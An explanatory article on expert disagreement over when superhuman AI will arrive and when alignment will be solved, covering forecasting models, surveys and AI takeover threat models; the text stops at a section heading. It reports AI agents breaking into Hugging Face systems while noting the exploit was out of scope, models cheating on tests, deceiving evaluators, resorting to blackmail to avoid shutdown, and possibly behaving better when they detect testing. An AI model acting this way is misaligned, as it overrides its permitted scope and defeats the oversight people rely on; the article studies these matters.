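# Expert disagreement over when superhuman AI will arrive and when alignment will be solved

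## The two dates and what "solved" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what year AI will first surpass the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work (the capability date) and what year anyone will first know how to make such a system reliably do what people intend (the alignment date). Some expect both within a few years, some expect neither for decades, and others expect one long before the other.

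Experts disagree partly about what will happen and partly about what "superhuman" and "solved" mean. Two people who agree on nearly everything can give dates ten years apart because one sets a higher bar for either term.

### Capability: superhuman AI, AGI and HLMI

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (February 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires the system to be far better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible, which excludes tasks like tic-tac-toe. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) that some experts mean an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence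 of humanity.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a skilled human across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar, but its exact definition also varies. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to operate largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. A system that only matched the median skilled adult on non-physical tasks would meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's.

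The group AI Impacts surveys researchers about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. It defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates researchers give depend on such definitions. In one respect, HLMI is a higher bar than superintelligence. If a machine could reason better than every living mathematician, but nobody could build a robot that did plumbing for less than a plumber's wage, superhuman AI would exist and HLMI would not.

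### How to read a forecast date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, declined to name a year for AGI in a 2016 comment at Econlib (2016). He said that he did not know, that nobody else had good knowledge either, and that "only probabilities matter". A careful forecast is therefore a spread of probability over many years. Take an invented forecaster who gives these chances that superhuman AI will exist by the end of each year:

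| Year | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by then | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

If T is the year of arrival, each entry is the probability that T is no later than the year above it. The median is the year in which that probability reaches one half, so this forecaster's median is 2040. This means the forecaster thinks superhuman AI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2040 as it is to arrive later or never, not that they predict it will arrive in 2040. The 10th percentile is 2029 and the 25th is 2032, so the same forecaster sees a one-in-four chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2032. There is no 90th percentile in this century, because the forecaster puts 20% on "after 2100 or never".

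This leftover probability matters when a survey reports a median "conditional on arrival by 2100". The condition excludes the 20%, so the median becomes the year in which the table reaches 40%, half of the remaining 80%. That year is 2036, four years earlier than the unconditional median, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. A survey's headline median also combines many people's answers, so it doesn't show how much they disagree or how uncertain each of them is.

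The date when alignment is solved would be harder to identify than the date when superhuman AI arrives. People would probably notice superhuman AI from what it did, but there is no agreed observation that would show whether alignment had been solved.

### Three senses of "solved"

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including where they cannot check its work. Researchers have rival definitions, some of which conflict. Alignment is separate from capability, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which classed the episode as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope",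 noted that other agents were doing it, and carried on. The agents had the skill to break in, and their own messages described the break-in as unintended, but they did not act on that information.

In the *behavioural sense*, alignment is solved when current models behave well. Developers can measure this to some extent. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the method in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). An auditing agent is given a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can only prevent by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. A separate model then grades the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than its predecessors from May 2025, and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. Leike called the measure "very imperfect" but the best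 available. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes the same trend across several measures, but adds that the improvement had not kept up with the higher stakes of more capable models.

In the *delegation sense*, alignment is solved when people have an AI they can trust to do the next stage of alignment research. Leike's version is a model that is as good at the research as his own team and that the team would trust more than itself to do it well. He argued that this is a much easier target than superintelligence, because people can still read and follow the work of a human-level researcher. OpenAI had adopted a plan of this kind in 2023, when Leike worked there. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the company's new team meant to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, use it to solve the rest of the problem, and have alignment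 for superintelligent AI within four years. This set a target of mid-2027, a rare public date for solving alignment. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

In the *general sense*, alignment is solved when a method works for AI of any capability. Carlsmith calls a standard close to this "safety at all scales", which means people can scale safely up to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build. He doesn't think humans should aim at it now. He uses a weaker definition, under which alignment is solved once people have built at least minimally superintelligent agents, can safely draw out their main abilities, and have not lost control. Those agents could then help with whatever comes next, or report that they see no safe way to go further.

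So one person can give three answers to "when will alignment be solved?", depending on what "solved" means. In January 2026 Leike thought that current models were in fairly good shape, though only "on easy mode", that the automated alignment researcher was in sight, and that aligning superintelligence was unsolved. An Anthropic researcher had taken a similar position in late 2025, calling most current models "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

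### A model that passes every test

Suppose a company trains a model and tests it in 10,000 varied scenarios, some of which give it a reason to lie, cheat on a task or resist shutdown. It passes every test, and users have no complaints. The company has then solved alignment for this model in the behavioural sense.

If the tests are independent and resemble real use, passing all 10,000 rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above roughly 3 in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. Tests can also stop resembling real use. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that information about testing can inflate a model's score. In January 2026, Leike thought that awareness of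 testing explained only a minor part of the improvement in Anthropic's models. He made no claim about other companies' models.

The tests don't show whether the company could now hand its alignment research to the model. Each scenario had a right answer that a grader could recognise, but much of research consists of what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results nobody can reliably score. His team spent a good part of 2025 on supervising AI at such tasks and made little progress. A model that never lies or sabotages anything might still conclude that a flawed safety technique works, and report so in good faith. Leike's answer is that progress in many areas of alignment research is measurable, and that people can read the rest of the research. He may well be right, but his claim needs evidence from research, and the 10,000 scenarios contain none.

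Whether alignment is solved in the general sense remains open for a different reason. The company got the model to behave well by reading its outputs, spotting faults and writing new training data to correct them. Every step relies on people understanding what they read. Once a successor does work that nobody at the company can follow, Leike expects the process to feel like improving a score on an evaluation "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (early 2026) that once models are very superhuman, "lots of stuff starts breaking down". This doesn't prove that the company's method would fail on the successor, but the test results cover only work that people could check, and the general sense concerns work beyond that.

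### Why the order of the dates matters

The habit of comparing the two dates grew out of early writing on AI risk. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* separated the creation of a mind at or above human level from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world. Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treats "Friendly AI" as a precaution against the global catastrophic risk of AI beyond the human level. A precaution has to be ready before the danger arrives, so it matters when each will come. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Yudkowsky's institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) from 2011 to 2015, drew the practical conclusion in a statement quoted in *What you wanted to know about AI part II*. He did not think AGI was likely in the next decade or two, but he wanted safety work to start anyway because he expected it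 to take several decades.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the comparison its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, which reconstructs the book's reasoning, includes his principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones. Here, that means trying to influence which date comes first. In a 2015 TED talk, excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, he said that making a superintelligence safe is an additional challenge on top of building one. The risk was that somebody would work out how to build it without working out how to make it safe. He wanted the safety problem solved in advance, but acknowledged, in a part of the talk reproduced by The Daily Grail, that people might not manage to solve all of it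 beforehand.

The fear behind this is loss of control, which Carlsmith defines as a situation in which AIs that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. With most technologies, engineers can find and repair faults after release. A superhuman system with the wrong aims would have a reason to block the repair, since being corrected would interfere with almost any aim, and it would be better at planning than the people attempting the repair. On this view, an alignment method that arrives a year after superhuman AI may be useless. Amadori and colleagues describe two camps that both expect superintelligence soon and accept that nobody could restrain a misaligned one, but disagree about whether a robust method of control will be ready in time.

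People who reject the premises care much less about the order. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, wrote that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK." According to Transformer, which quotes him, his reason is that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith's definitions also allow capability to come first without disaster. He counts a problem as "handled" if superintelligent agents exist, people can safely use them only for limited work such as mathematics, and nobody loses control. Things can also go badly in the hoped-for order, if one developer has a solution but a less careful one has already let a rogue system loose.

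### The case against a solution date

Großmann quotes MIRI's position that AI development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He thinks that time will never come, and others also object to this view.

Großmann first argues that alignment has no fixed target, because human values differ between people and change over the decades. AI systems that millions of people talk to may also change those values, and with them the standard by which the systems are judged. He then points to proofs that, even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Finally, he argues that even if every system were aligned, competition and feedback between the many systems in a society could still cause harm.

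The proofs are less decisive than they might seem because, as Großmann himself says, they concern the worst case. He also grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The proofs therefore have little effect on the behavioural sense of "solved". They affect the general sense most, though Carlsmith had already dropped permanence as a requirement. The point about the moving target is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any sense of "solved" that refers to what people want.

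Some papers on institutions and human-machine interaction reach similar conclusions. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) treats alignment as governance that continues for as long as the system runs, and warns that people who believe they have finished will stop monitoring it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature survey, doubts that any single mechanism will be enough and expects regular monitoring over a system's whole lifetime. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests asking "to what problem?" when someone presents a model as a solution.

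For these writers, asking when alignment will be solved is a bit like asking when computer security will be solved. If pressed for a year, Großmann would presumably have to answer "never", and so would someone convinced that superhuman AI must escape human control. Their answers would look the same in a table of alignment dates, even though Großmann expects permanent maintenance and the other person expects catastrophe.

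## Four combinations of views and what each implies

A researcher can expect superhuman AI soon and still think alignment will be ready for it, or expect it a lifetime from now and doubt that anyone will ever align it, so the two questions give four combinations of views. "Early" below means expecting superhuman AI within about twenty years. "Easier" means expecting methods like today's, improved step by step, to mostly solve alignment, and "harder" means thinking that alignment needs something nobody has yet. The cut-offs are rough, and several prominent people have spoken clearly about only one of the two questions.

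| | Alignment easier | Alignment harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman AI early** | The two dates lie close together, so a year or two matters a lot | Capability comes well before alignment unless somebody holds it back |
| **Superhuman AI late** | Ordinary engineering has decades to find and fix faults | Decades may be enough, if the right research starts in time |

### Early capability, easier alignment

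Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further out. By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is close to superhuman AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he said that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

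Amodei presumably expects alignment to be solved fairly close to when superhuman AI arrives. In the September essay, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment. Someone who expected alignment to take another thirty years wouldn't expect two to help much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He hasn't called alignment easy, and according to Transformer, he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

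Leike fits here with a qualification. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) he gave no year for superhuman AI, but he thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. In 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he later said "didn't age well". Companies were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on tasks, and several of the resulting models had cheated on tests or deceived their evaluators. His later optimism covers the behavioural and delegation senses of "solved" but not the general one, and he warned that faster AI research might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

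Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is harder to place in one of the four groups. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This suggests he thinks AI is moving fast, but he could have said the same whether he thought alignment was five years away or fifty.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the most explicit numbers in *My AI Opinions* (2026), which defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The "superhuman gap" is the time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different system may lead in each field. The "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. The "point of no return" is when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI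 that tried to eliminate them.

| Alexander's estimate (2026) | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Superhuman gap | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |
| From AGI to the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

Adding the first two medians puts superhuman AI at 2038. The true median is probably somewhat later, because a long delay in either step makes the total wait long, but 2038 is a reasonable approximation. His median superhuman gap is also shorter than his median diffusion gap. So in most of the futures he imagines, AI smarter than any genius exists before ordinary offices have finished adopting AI that is only as good as their staff, and society gets little practice with the weaker kind.

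The gap matters for alignment because AI that can do most knowledge work might also do alignment research. Alexander suggests that the least intelligent AI able to solve alignment might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies of it for the equivalent of centuries. If that AI arrives before AI that humans cannot stop, alignment will be solved first. He is therefore comparing the arrival dates of two kinds of AI, whereas most people compare AI progress with a human research programme. He estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs humans cannot stop would want to eliminate humanity, given companies' current safety efforts, and a 50% chance if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage. He calls himself more optimistic than the average person who thinks about AI safety, and says this is probably because he doesn't understand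 the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

### Early capability, harder alignment

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is so hard that current methods won't achieve even a very modest version of it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he said he would accept an AGI that could do one important superhuman engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't require perfect values or proof that nothing could go wrong. His bar in that essay is lower than Leike's or Amodei's, and he still expected existing techniques to miss it, so his disagreement with them isn't just about what counts as "solved".

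He is less definite about the capability date, since he has long refused to name a year. He is listed here because Transformer described him in early 2026 as still fearing that researchers would not have enough time to learn from their mistakes before AGI, which is a claim about the order of the two dates. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares was more specific in 2022. Soares expected a handful of years at most between the first rudimentary AGI and the point where it would be too late, and said that "decades" of further progress on alignment would take longer than his median forecast allowed.

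A less extreme version appears in *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026), which guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. At the current rate, the work would not be finished by the time the essay forecasts superintelligence. The essay proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining some time as well.

People with this combination of views want much more delay than Amodei does. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, in November 2026 that if humanity built superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". If he is right, slowing down for two years mostly postpones the disaster, which is why MIRI wants development to stop. Amodei and Scher can both sign a statement that AI is moving too fast and still disagree about what to do next.

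### Late capability

Most people who expect slower progress hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. They think AI will take over many human tasks without causing extinction, ending the economy as people know it or letting one state dominate all the others. They range from those who are delighted by this to those who expect serious harm to workers.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, shares at least the low estimate of catastrophe. TVW reported in November 2026 that he has argued the risks of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and named "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. Amadori and colleagues, citing a list on Wikipedia, give his estimate of the probability of extinction as 0%. Neither statement includes a date for superhuman AI. A person can think a takeover unlikely because the technology is far off, because engineers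 will be able to control it, or because it will have no motive to seek power, and these reasons put people in different groups.

*My AI Opinions* gives indirect evidence of who expects late dates. Alexander leaves room for AGI after 2045 partly because the team behind the idea of AI "as a normal technology" seems to think it possible. He calls the research organisation Epoch AI the smartest people he knows with late timelines, but someone there told him he had misread their reasons.

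People who expect superhuman AI to arrive late and alignment to be easier see making AI behave as an engineering job, like making aircraft safe. They think it needs money and care but faces no approaching deadline. Questions such as who owns the systems then seem more urgent to them, as they do to LeCun.

Muehlhauser, the former MIRI director who expected safety work to take several decades, held the remaining combination. On this view, the work may need to start soon even though superhuman AI is far away. If alignment takes forty years and superhuman AI takes forty-five, starting six years late means alignment is solved a year after superhuman AI arrives. People who hold this view also have to work out what to study, since they may not know what the eventual systems will look like.

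### The chance that alignment comes first

A small model shows how the two beliefs combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a person's uncertainty about each waiting time is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times fairly well, because they can't be negative and some of them turn out very long. Then

P(alignment first) = Φ( ln(mC / mA) / √(sC² + sA² − 2·r·sC·sA) )

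- mC is the median wait, in years, until superhuman AI exists.
- mA is the median wait until alignment is solved, in whichever sense the person has chosen.
- sC and sA are the spreads, which measure how unsure the person is about each wait.
- r is the correlation between the two waits in that person's mind. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if a shorter wait for one would lead them to expect a shorter wait for the other.
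- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, so Φ(0) is 50%.

Alignment comes first when the logarithm of the wait for it is smaller than the logarithm of the wait for superhuman AI. If the two logarithms are jointly normal, their difference is also normal, which gives the formula. The difference is centred on the gap between their medians, and the square root in the formula is its standard deviation.

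This example uses spreads of sC = 0.8 for capability and sA = 1.0 for alignment, which give suitably wide ranges. With a median wait of 6 years, superhuman AI has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2.7 and 13 years from now. With a median wait of 12 years, alignment has the same chance of being solved between 4.4 and 33 years from now.

| Median wait for capability | Median wait for alignment | r | Chance that alignment comes first |
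|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12 years | 0 | 29% |
| 6 years | 12 years | 0.6 | 20% |
| 10.8 years | 12 years | 0 | 47% |
| 6 years | 4 years | 0 | 62% |
| 30 years | 20 years | 0 | 62% |

In the first row, the median wait for alignment is twice that for superhuman AI, but alignment still has a 29% chance of coming first because both waits are so uncertain. Raising r, the correlation between the waits, to 0.6 lowers this chance to 20%, because when alignment is solved surprisingly soon, superhuman AI tends to arrive soon too. The effect reverses when alignment is more likely to come first. With medians of 6 years for superhuman AI and 4 years for alignment, the same change in r raises the chance from 62% to 69%.

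The third row multiplies every wait for superhuman AI by 1.8 and leaves the waits for alignment unchanged, which raises the chance that alignment is solved first from 29% to 47%. Lengthening both waits by the same factor would not change this chance, because the formula uses only the ratio of the medians. Amodei's proposal therefore depends on whether people could keep doing alignment research at full speed while capability research slowed.

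The last two rows describe people who give the same chance that alignment will be ready, although one expects superhuman AI in about 6 years and the other in about 30. They would still plan differently, because the first gives a 74% chance of superhuman AI within ten years and the second gives 8%.

Early dates also make a short delay more valuable. Someone whose median is 2 years for superhuman AI and 4 years for alignment gives alignment a 29% chance of coming first. If a slowdown moves the AI median back by two years, that chance rises to 50%. Someone with medians of 20 and 40 years also starts at 29%, but the same delay raises the chance to only 32%. This may explain part of Amodei's enthusiasm for an extra year or two, and why people with late dates find the proposal odd.

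In November 2026 Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The formula's inputs aren't fixed either, because companies and governments partly decide how long it takes to build superhuman AI and to solve alignment.

The model also assumes that someone will eventually solve alignment. A person who sees a separate 20% chance that nobody ever will should multiply the result by 0.8, which lowers it from 29% to about 24%.

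### Spreading belief over levels of difficulty

How hard alignment will be is very uncertain. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in 2023 that people should spread their probability over a range of difficulties instead of picking one. His diagram marks five levels: trivial, as hard as inventing the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as P versus NP (a computer science problem that has been open for over fifty years), and impossible. Each person draws a curve showing how likely they think each level is. Olah saw safety research as starting at the easy end of this range, with each new technique making the outcome safe in some harder scenarios. The remaining danger lies in the scenarios that are harder still.

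Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, used the diagram in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thought alignment was at the trivial or steam-engine level if developers only had to train away faults they could detect in a model's behaviour, and he expected to succeed in that case. He saw little evidence yet to rule out the Apollo level. He somewhat doubted that alignment was at the P versus NP level, but thought it might be close.

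How hard alignment is doesn't determine when it will be solved, because even a solvable problem can go unsolved if too few people work on it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from around the end of 2025, argues that developers could fail to solve even an easy version, and puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% in a favourable scenario. Some readers objected that Olah's labels stand for total effort, so a steam-engine world already includes the clumsy failures along the way. Nobody seems to have settled which reading is right. Transformer gives two more examples of this distinction between difficulty and timing. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, and Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

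The formula can use Olah's curve directly. The weights and waiting times in the table below are again invented. The table uses an r of 0 and a spread of 0.5 for the alignment wait within each level, since knowing the level would remove much of the uncertainty.

| Level of difficulty | Probability | Median wait for alignment | Alignment first if capability takes 6 years | Alignment first if capability takes 12 years |
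|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 10% | 2 years | 88% | 97% |
| Steam engine | 25% | 5 years | 58% | 82% |
| Apollo | 40% | 12 years | 23% | 50% |
| P versus NP | 20% | 50 years | 1% | 7% |
| Impossible | 5% | never | 0% | 0% |
| **All levels, weighted** | 100% | | **33%** | **52%** |

Doubling the wait for superhuman AI raises the total probability that alignment is solved first by 19 percentage points, with 11 coming from the Apollo row and 6 from the steam-engine row. Extra time makes little difference in the trivial world, where alignment would probably be solved first anyway, or in the two hardest, where it would probably still come too late. People who put nearly all their probability at either end of Olah's scale therefore have less reason to want a moderate slowdown than those in the middle, and those at the hard end have reason to want an indefinite stop.

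Evidence can also move the whole curve. Transformer reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. One reason he gave was that current models are better aligned than he had expected. That is a change in his view of how hard alignment is, and he could have made it without changing his estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive.

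### Why the two beliefs move together

In practice, people seldom choose the two dates separately. Both depend on what kind of machine they think superhuman AI will be.

Suppose superhuman AI descends from today's language models. These models learned from vast amounts of human writing and can already answer questions in quantum physics, so the route to superhuman AI looks short. The same training gave them some grasp of what people want. In 2019 prominent researchers were still debating whether an AI would ever understand human values. They had in mind systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without any data on human preferences. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that training on human text produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". A model that understands human values won't necessarily act on them, but the success of language models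 is a reason to expect both superhuman AI and a solution to alignment sooner.

Reinforcement learning brings superhuman AI closer and makes alignment take longer to solve. It makes models better at long tasks, but it rewards whatever raises the score, including behavior developers don't want. Hubinger worries most about training models on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time, such as running a company for profit. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task, so the training would reward it directly. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of proving catastrophic, higher than any other route he considered. In November 2025 he still found it the most concerning, although developers had not yet done much training of this kind. People who expect the final advances toward superhuman AI to rely on such training will tend to hold the "early and harder" view.

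Others think that language models will stall and that superhuman AI will need a different basic design. *My AI Opinions* mentions one possible reason, which is that AI might need a kind of continuous learning and memory that current designs can only imitate crudely. Needing a new design would push the capability date back. It might also push the alignment date back, since techniques developed for language models may not work on the new design. In September 2026 Amodei said that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense for a similar reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If superhuman AI needs a new design, alignment research on today's models may have the same limitation. Amodei himself expects powerful AI to resemble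 current language models, so in his view this research will still apply.

These explanations for why people differ also affect r, the correlation between the two dates within one person's beliefs. Someone unsure whether language models will be enough should have a positive r, because both dates are early if they are enough and late if they aren't. Someone unsure how much reinforcement learning the last stretch will need should lean towards a negative r. In the first example above, an r of −0.6 would raise the chance that alignment comes first from 29% to 33%. AI able to speed up capability research could probably speed up some alignment research too, which is another reason for a positive r. On balance, a positive r seems more natural, but any particular value would be hard to defend.

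### Work that more people can speed up, and work that takes its time

Whether money can bring the alignment date forward depends on whether researchers can divide up the work. Soares illustrated the problem in 2022 with made-up numbers. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can run side by side, but each needs 25 years of one line of thought, which hiring more people doesn't shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer makes success impossible because only 24 years would remain, even if it also gets all 900 parallel person-years done at once.

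Soares was arguing against one use of differential technological development, Bostrom's principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Some researchers defend work that improves both capability and alignment by saying that it helps alignment more. Soares thought this was the wrong comparison, because their work mostly adds to the parallel part, which would get done anyway, and uses up calendar time that the sequential part needs.

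Soares expects a large sequential part because of the history of mathematics and physics. A field often builds on slightly wrong concepts for a generation, until people who grew up with them see how to replace them, and alignment might need several rounds of this. He granted that studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people. Engineering can also go faster with more people, as wartime projects have shown. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike described a success of the engineering kind. His team added some training examples and tasks aimed at "agentic misalignment", such as a model resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate fell to essentially zero. Soares's 25-year pieces may not exist if most of alignment is like that, but they might if it needs new theory.

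The formula has no minimum time for alignment, and adding one also makes a late date for superhuman AI much better news than an early one. Suppose alignment cannot take less than 25 years. Someone with a 6-year median for superhuman AI, and the same spread as before, gives only a 4% chance that it will take longer than 25 years, so alignment has at most a 4% chance of coming first. For someone with a 30-year median, that chance is at most 59%. Without the minimum, these two people could agree exactly on the risk, as in the earlier table.

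Running millions of AI researchers might not remove the problem. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives reasons in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two teams doing the same work produce one result, so extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Many experiments also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

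Trammell is writing about technology in general and AI capability in particular, so his argument applies to both dates. If methods for coordinating research improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, capability could still take off as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, capability could take off later, or just grow at a faster steady rate. Such limits would help alignment if capability research had the longer chains of dependent steps, and hurt it if alignment research did, as Soares expects. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how large these limits are. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

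## What surveys of AI researchers report

Amodei, Yudkowsky and the other people quoted so far all chose to speak publicly about the future of AI. Most AI researchers never do, so learning their views takes a survey. AI Impacts has run four since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time. Its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024.

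### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys based on recent publication at leading AI venues, regardless of their views about the future. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. The fullest press account of the latest round comes from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

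| Round | Venues | Response rate | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 17% | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues give 2060 instead of 2059. This is probably rounding, since their estimate of 37 years, counted from the summer of 2022, ends in mid-2059. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

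Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight years of that drop reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect researchers revising their forecasts. Most of the change happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The extra venues surveyed in 2023 don't explain the change, because that year's respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as everyone else.

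Each date in the table is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not an ordinary median of their answers. AI Impacts gets three points from each person, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. It fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's points and then averages the curves.

That year can differ considerably from the typical respondent's own date. Suppose two of three researchers give HLMI a 60% chance by 2040, and the third gives it 3%. The average is 41%, so the group's date falls after 2040 even though most of the group thinks HLMI will probably exist by then. If their answers for 2050 are 75%, 70% and 5%, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2050. To try other ways of combining the 2023 answers, readers can use the open-source code that Tom Adamczewski released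 with the new analysis announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024).

In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached 10% in 2027, so researchers had not ruled out the 2020s. Individual answers varied very widely in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues could estimate the average more precisely in 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

AI Impacts also asks what happens after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Scott Alexander's median gap is shorter, at four years, even though he counts from AGI, a much lower bar. People who take 2042 from the survey as the date for superintelligence are therefore probably attributing an earlier forecast to researchers than they gave. That reading would be right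 only if superhuman reasoning arrives well before cheap robots that can do physical work such as plumbing, and the survey questions don't separate the two.

### How wording moves the date

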